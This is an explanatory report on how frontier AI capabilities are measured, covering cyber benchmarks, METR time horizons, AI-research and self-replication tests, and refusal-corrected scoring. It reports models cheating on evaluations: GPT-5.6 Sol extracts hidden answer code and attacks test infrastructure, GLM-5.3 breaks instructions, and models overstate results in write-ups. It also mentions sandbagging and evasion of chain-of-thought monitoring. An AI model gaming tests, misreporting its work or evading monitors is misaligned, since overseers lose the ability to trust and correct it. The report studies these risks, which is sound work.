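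The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 short tasks, graded by the experience a person would need to complete them. An apprentice task requires roughly one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, a practitioner task three to ten, and an expert task more than ten. Another level is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that it uses 70 of the tasks to compare models over time. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, so solving one more of them raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

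CyberGym uses 1,507 known flaws in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and writes code to make the faulty program crash. The attempt counts only if the same code doesn't crash the repaired version, which is evidence that the model hit the right flaw. The score is the share of flaws on which the model succeeds, and it doesn't include how long the tasks would take a person.

Crashing a program falls far short of controlling it, and two newer tests measure more of the progress from one to the other. ExploitBench gives the model 41 flaws in a browser component and awards up to 16 points for each, depending on how much control the model gains. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only for full success. Its developers told Epoch AI that full success is possible on only 60–70% of them. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 50% has succeeded on about 77% of the flaws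 that can be solved.

Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The score is the average number of steps completed over ten runs.

OpenAI runs 15 ranges of its own. It counts only complete successes, and a model passes a range if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that always stalls after 16 of 32 steps would score 50% under AISI's rule and zero under OpenAI's. But a model with a 20% chance of completing a range on each attempt has a 97% chance of passing it in 16 independent attempts. Percentages from two ranges are comparable only if the evaluators used the same rule and the same number of attempts.

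An automatic check can also accept a success that an evaluator might reject. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A correct answer reached by breaking instructions shows some ability, though perhaps not the one the evaluator wanted to measure.

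### From apprentice tasks to whole networks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025, they completed half on average, and AISI had tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. Over about the same period, the length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes of expert work to over an hour. AISI estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months.

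*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a faster rate of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts just over three hours. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on the tasks it had failed, its figure rose to 10.5 hours. AISI spent two weeks improving another model's tools and instructions, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Some of the measured progress can therefore come from larger token budgets and better tools and instructions.

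In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could secure their software. On Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which combines many cyber tests into a single number, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

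Scores have kept rising since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Cyber ECI scores of 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview, and 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders in October 2026. They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. CyScenarioBench requires a model to complete an entire operation. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0% on it, and by June Mythos Preview had reached 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, had reached 36.7%.

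The older tests can no longer measure this progress. Epoch AI judged in June that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym. The model also solved everything in SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's test on programs that handle cryptocurrency. Some observers had concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, and partly because some of the results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a clear difference between the two models.

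A test can be saturated at a score well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make it clear that the model must use the flaw described. According to Anthropic, leading models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, so in many of the attempts scored as failures, the model may have crashed the program using a different flaw.

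Small differences on CyberGym therefore mean little. In August, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. The difference is about eleven flaws out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 scored lower than Mythos 5 on other cyber tests.

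AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, few of the security tools that real companies use, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A high score on them shows what a model could do to a poorly defended network. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* described harder ranges that AISI had built with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest one.

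### Why cyber scores follow coding ability

Nearly every task described so far is a programming task, so a model that improves at ordinary software work should also improve at these tests, even if its developer never had security in mind.

GLM-5.3 comes close to an experiment on this point. Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the later training. That training consisted largely of programming exercises on simulated developer workstations. The model's ExploitBench score more than doubled, to 54.4%, and Z.ai titled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". However, "emergent" is Z.ai's own description, and any security exercises in the training would also help explain the gain.

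Cyber and general rankings also agree at the top. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on both the Cyber ECI and Epoch AI's general index, where each scored 169. Overlapping tests don't explain the agreement. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity, so the cyber version needed 34 additional benchmarks.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, looks like an exception. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Other estimates put the best open-weight models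 only about four months behind in general ability, so this could be a weakness specific to cyber. But scores on hard tests can change quickly. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a gap this large may represent only a few months of progress.

The link with general ability may also be weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, had used other AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clear advance was in exploiting them. In June it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in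 source code, so the available scores mostly measure exploitation.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. If open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber ability by some months, defenders have that long to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated this lag using the Cyber ECI. Epoch AI had published an average lag for general ability in May. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered an estimate by Mozilla in September, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gave another in December.

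| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | General | Leading Chinese models | 4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

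The way the estimates count time could explain much of why open-weight models seem two or three months further behind in cyber than in general ability. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the Cyber ECI, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting from those releases to October gives a lag of six to seven months, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, four to five months after them. AISI measures lag between release dates, which puts GLM-5.3's cyber lag close to the four months estimated for general ability.

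The date of the estimate also matters, because a lag measured up to the present grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops. Barry's estimate came two months after GLM-5.3 and a week before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the company promised for 4 November, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. An average over several months, like Epoch AI's in May, is less sensitive to timing.

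Epoch AI puts the cyber and general indices on the same scale, so the gaps can also be compared in points instead of months. GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the leaders in cyber in October, while the average general gap reported in May was 8 points. This comparison is inconclusive because it again sets a single date against an average, and the figures involve different models.

The estimate of the general lag may also be too low. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for well-known benchmarks, which would make their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. A lag of four months on public tests could therefore be nearly eight on private ones, more than the estimate for cyber. Private testing may exaggerate the gap, though, because evaluators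 often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform worse. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated open-weight models.

The closest comparison uses one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for both cyber and general ability. It roughly matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's new ranges and came out about four and a half months later. Raschka puts its general lag at about three months. This suggests a slightly longer lag in cyber, but it is only one model, and the two methods differ. The estimates support a lag of several months in both abilities, but they are too rough to show that cyber is a special weakness of open-weight models. It also wouldn't be the only one, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

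### One score for attack and defence

Attackers need to find flaws and then exploit them. Defenders need both skills too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms, which saves human reviewers time, partly to its skill at exploitation. Of the benchmarks Epoch AI compiled, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM deals explicitly with defence. In that test, the model reads threat reports and writes rules for detecting the threats.

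The same result can therefore be presented as good news or bad. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as good for defenders and offered to scan open-source software for flaws, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model once its weights were public. Z.ai says the model has found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Developers can fix those flaws, but an attacker with the same model could look for others.

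Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach, guardrails prevented leading American models from helping, and it used GLM-5.2 instead. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That lack of refusals is worrying if the user is a criminal.

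A higher score can be good or bad news, depending on things the test doesn't measure, such as who gets the model first and how quickly they repair the flaws it finds. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, 21 major organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from extra spending on searching for them. Epoch AI argues that if everyone had the same ability, developers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

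It also depends on what attackers need. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real operations. But Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag puzzles. Attackers want easy money, and they can still get it by using flaws that have been public for years. By September 2026, he had seen little evidence that attackers were commonly using AI to create attacks on previously unknown flaws, which is the skill the hardest tests come closest to measuring.

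## Autonomy tests: long tasks and AI research

Autonomy tests measure how much work a model can do without a person's help. They cover three of the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023: long-horizon planning, AI development and self-proliferation. AI development is on the list because each improvement in AI could speed up the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that some economic models predict that AI agents doing AI research could compress many years of progress into months. METR is a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team.

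In an autonomy test, the model debugs programs, trains small AI models or sets up servers. Many engineers do this work for a living, so a high score, which evaluators treat as a warning, would also give customers a reason to buy the model.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need. The cyber time horizons in the previous section use the same idea. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four main steps:

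1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
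4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the item response curve used earlier for ability and difficulty:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then h divided by t. On a 30-minute task the odds are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80%. On a two-hour task they are even, or 50%, and on an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

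For real models, the gap is often wider. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and an hour and a half for 80%. The shorter figure is more relevant to anyone who needs 80% reliability.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can succeed consistently on some tasks of a given length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

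The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The human times are also fairly long, because METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

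### Few long tasks and wide margins

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in 2024. GPT-5.2 reached about six hours in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in early 2026.

The recent figures are much less certain than the older ones, mainly because there are too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human completion times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. When a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on its results on the few long ones. METR considers any measurement above 16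 hours unreliable with this task set.

Horizon estimates also depend on the tasks used. When METR enlarged and revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

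The trend is more dependable than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most of the experts failed can look shorter than it is.

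Comparisons between models may also be more reliable than the wide intervals suggest. The intervals account for the fact that METR could have picked entirely different tasks, but the models being compared attempt largely the same ones. A task-by-task comparison may therefore show a clear difference between two models even if their intervals overlap.

The same proportional increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30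 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so time horizons overstate it relative to later progress.

Very long horizons are hard to interpret because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that takes months involves other people. METR (2026) asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with no supervision, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give, but the current tasks can't settle the question.

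### When cheating changes the score

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but this model's result depended heavily on how they were counted.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
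|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | No reliable estimate |

Cheating is a propensity, but here it interferes with measuring capability. Counting cheating runs as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with engineering it may not be able to do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The problem affects more than one model. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

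METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on evidence of general capability instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and METR concluded that it could not fully automate AI research.

### Can models do AI research?

METR's RE-Bench (2024) became the model for later tests of whether AI can do AI research. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Each problem comes with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0, and METR's strong solution scores 1. To give a human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

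The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could try many small changes quickly, but the experts made better use of extra time. RE-Bench later supplied some of the tasks used to measure the time horizon.

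Engineering of this kind is only part of research, since the evaluator has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as progress. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a test that comes closer to invention. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch AI gives each result as a share of the human method's gain, which amounts to:

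score = (model's result − starting result) / (human method's result − starting result).

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a result from 60 to 70, the models would have raised it to 61.5 and 60.2, respectively. The models overstated these results in their write-ups, so a manager who read only those would have overestimated the models.

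Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. Their results are harder to interpret because a model that remembers the method needs only to implement it. The higher scores could come from better research ability, memory, or both. Separating the two would require a test based on a method too recent for the newer models to know. A comparison with one human method is also weak evidence for ranking GPT-5.6 Sol above Claude Fable 5 at research in general.

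Another approach, which needs no known numerical target, is to have researchers grade an agent's work on the central question of their own unpublished paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such case studies from 2026. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both results. Researchers can judge things that an automatic check would miss, such as whether an experiment answers the question. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already settled on their own answers.

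METR also published new measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and others that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

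The difference may come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check success immediately, as with code and mathematics. Checking whether a new research direction was a good choice takes longer. Automatic tests also depend on results that a program can check quickly, so they are most informative about the skills that training improves most easily.

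### Skills for self-replication

Evaluators can't safely let a model copy itself across the internet, so they test the component skills separately on isolated systems. To replicate, a model would have to obtain a copy of its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on a new machine and keep running there. In a test, the weights might be a dummy file and the cloud provider might be simulated. Some evaluators also give credit for reaching milestones within a task, as Phuong and her colleagues did with Gemini.

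Most of the skills needed for self-replication are routine in cloud computing. An engineer who moves a company's AI model to a new data centre copies the weights, rents servers and makes sure the software restarts after a crash. These steps become self-replication when the model takes them without permission, and a test of whether it can take them doesn't measure whether it would. A few skills are more specific to self-replication, such as getting past identity checks or hiding from administrators, so evaluators learn more from the result for each skill than from an average.

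An average score across components can also overstate how often a model completes the whole task. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time, with independent failures and one attempt per step, it completes all four only 41% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 95% would roughly double that, to 81%. A model that detects its mistakes and tries again could do better than these figures, unless a failed attempt alerts somebody.

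### A warning sign or a better product

The same arithmetic applies to any long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes its growth mainly to models becoming more reliable, recovering better from mistakes, and improving at logical reasoning and tool use. Developers advertise improvements in these same abilities, often with results from similar software benchmarks.

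Dangerous and general capability are harder to separate in autonomy than in biology or cybersecurity. A biology test can include questions about viruses, and a cyber test can require a working attack, but a test of AI research measures how well the model does ordinary AI research. Even a developer willing to give up some usefulness for safety would have trouble removing the dangerous part, because an agent that can't debug a training program or recover from an error is a poor software engineer. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current models automate each one, but these tasks are still the normal work of an AI company.

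People who treat reliability as a sign of danger worry about what happens when humans no longer need to check each step. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports METR's suggestion that substantially automating AI research may require a horizon of tens of hours, and catastrophic harm to society a horizon of a month. The essay expresses scepticism about extrapolating that far. If METR is right, though, leading models may be close to the horizon needed to automate much of AI research.

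In a study published in November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. So models that can't invent a method alone can still speed up the people they work with.

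Anthropic's safety policy treats such a doubling as a threshold if it is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. The public can do little to check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

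Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast general capabilities are improving, so a steeper rise on a general capability index is itself part of the evidence of danger.

The same scores can also be read as a measure of product quality because, as *How to game the METR plot* argues, developers are actively trying to improve on the kinds of tasks METR uses. A longer time horizon could therefore mean that companies have made a better tool for well-defined software work, with less progress elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two with the highest general capability scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

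Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this argument using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. He finds that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and would put that figure at about 12 minutes.

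The size of the gap depends on Naam's method. He estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, which adds uncertainty to METR's own. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would lower the internal figures. Still, a gap this large is hard to dismiss, and it is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. The gap is also compatible with faster research at Anthropic, because an agent that often fails can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot.

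The time horizon can't show which reading is right for a particular model, because a useful assistant and a dangerous one could have the same score. The answer depends partly on what the model can access. A coding agent that can edit only one project, and can't reach its own weights or large amounts of computing power, has little opportunity to replicate or to redirect a company's research. Inside an AI company, the same model may run experiments on its successors. Evaluators would need to know what permissions it has, how many copies run at once, and how much of the research it carries out.

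A model's propensity to misbehave matters more as the model becomes more reliable, because a reliable model would also pursue a harmful goal more effectively. METR thinks the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by their capability than by their alignment, but expects alignment to matter more as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it.

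Evidence about oversight would show whether people can catch a problem before it does damage. METR credits OpenAI with extensively monitoring its internal use of models and with not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Penalising bad intentions in that text could teach a model to hide them. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. Testing a model before release can't rule this out, and METR argues that outside evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

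## Running a test and judging the result against a threshold

A developer with a score from one of these tests still has to decide whether the model needs more protection. Developers state their capability thresholds in words, such as the ability to help somebody with a science degree make a biological weapon, and no score translates directly into such a statement. The usual procedure for getting from one to the other has seven steps:

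1. Choose a threat and the capability threshold that goes with it.
2. Get a version of the model with its safeguards removed or reduced.
3. Bring out the best performance the model can give.
4. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
5. Compare the result with what people can do.
6. Allow a margin for improvements after the test.
7. Decide whether the results rule out the threshold and, if they don't, what protections the model needs.

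### Choosing the threat and the test

Evaluators start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it, and what currently stops them. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It then sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to make those paths possible.

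*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways to test for a threat. A developer can compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that it judged safe. It can test whether the model removes a bottleneck, a step that experts think stops most attackers, such as laboratory technique. Or it can simulate much of the attack, as the 2025 laboratory trial did.

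Comparing a new model with an earlier one relies on the link between dangerous and general capability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader ability, such as general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Google also considers general benchmarks when deciding whether an updated model needs new dangerous-capability tests. This works well when the new model is weaker than its predecessor at everything, but it is riskier when the two score about the same overall, because the new model could still have improved in a narrow field that matters for an attack.

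### Why the best performance counts

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to get a model's best performance on a test. They look for the maximum because an attacker can try many prompts, give the model better tools and keep only the answers that work. If a model writes a working exploit in 5% of its attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one, so the 5% average greatly understates the danger.

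This calculation assumes that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. An attacker can easily check an exploit by running it, but a novice following advice on growing a virus might discover that the advice was wrong only after a failed experiment. The model's average accuracy matters more in that case.

Developers have not always elicited as much capability from their models as they could. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities was low. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven companies' policies covered elicitation, out of at least twelve companies with a policy.

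Google says its evaluations need to be conservative because other people may put far more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing them. AI research is an exception, since Google doesn't expect any other group to try harder at it. For the AI research threshold, Google may use its own researchers' progress as evidence.

A propensity test instead measures the model's typical behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports both capability and propensity results for GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, Astra scored 100% in a configuration with fewer restrictions than the public version. OpenAI also gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

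The ExploitBench score measures what Astra can do under favourable conditions. The cheating rate estimates how often a model misbehaves, so the evaluator has to count every run. The test conditions should also resemble those the model will work in. If OpenAI had searched for a prompt that made Astra cheat, it would have learned how robust the model's training was, but not how the model usually behaves. Rare failures still matter when the possible harm is severe, and finding them takes many realistic runs.

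Deliberate underperformance can defeat elicitation, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its monitoring can miss it.

### Correcting for refusals

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model refuses 60 of them and gets 28 of the other 40 right. With N questions, r refusals and c correct answers, the evaluator can report three results:

- raw score = c / N = 28 / 100 = 28%
- refusal-corrected score = c / (N − r) = 28 / 40 = 70%
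- possible range = c / N to (c + r) / N = 28% to 88%

The raw score, in which every refusal counts as a wrong answer, describes what an ordinary user would get from this version of the model. The refusal-corrected score relies on the assumption that the model would do as well on the questions it refused as it did on the others. The range requires no assumption about the refused questions, because it runs from the score the model would have if it got all 60 wrong to the score it would have if it got them all right.

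The assumption behind the 70% often fails, because models don't refuse at random. If the model refused the hardest questions and would have got only 40% of them right, its true score is 52%. If it refused questions in the field it knows best and would have got 90% of them right, its true score is 82%. With only 40 answers, the 70% also has a sampling error of about 14 percentage points either way.

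The width of the range always equals the refusal rate, so when the rate is high, an evaluator will learn more from testing a version of the model that refuses less than from correcting the score.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. The biology filter on OpenAI's API was off throughout, but the model still had its refusal training, so SecureBio was testing a model with reduced safeguards rather than a helpful-only model.

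The newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and refused no questions, so its raw and refusal-corrected scores were the same. SecureBio also gave it three other written tests, on which some older models had higher refusal-corrected scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refusals | Models with higher refusal-corrected scores, and their refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | None | None |
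| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4 (over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 (about 16% each) |

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers viruses that experts consider especially easy to misuse or dangerous if misused, which probably explains why models refuse so much of it. Claude Opus 4's higher score is based on fewer than a tenth of its attempts, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how the model would do on the whole test. Even GPT-5.4's lead is uncertain. If its refusal-corrected score were 70%, for example, its possible range would be about 46% to 81%, which includes GPT-5.5's 64.7%.

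Raw scores would be even more misleading. Claude Opus 4's raw score on this test can't have been above 10%, so a chart of raw scores would appear to show a very large jump in dangerous knowledge between it and GPT-5.5, mostly because refusals fell. Safety classifiers may account for some of the older models' refusals, since they were on when SecureBio measured GPT-5.4's refusals on another test but off for GPT-5.5.

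GPT-5.5 refused more often on practical tasks. It wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts to get DNA orders past suppliers' checks, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. SecureBio also gave it nine tasks from a dual-use protein design project. Every run of the planning task contained a refusal, but the model often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements.

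If 10 of the 60 refusals in the earlier example contained a correct answer, the user would have received 38 correct answers, and the bottom of the range would rise from 28% to 38%. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for the protein tasks exclude every run containing a refusal, which leaves no runs to score for the planning task. Evaluators need to grade the content of refusals as well as count them.

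SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with human experts on all four written tests. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the virology test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. However, many experts had answered only some of the questions. On World Class Bio, the only expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered just two questions.

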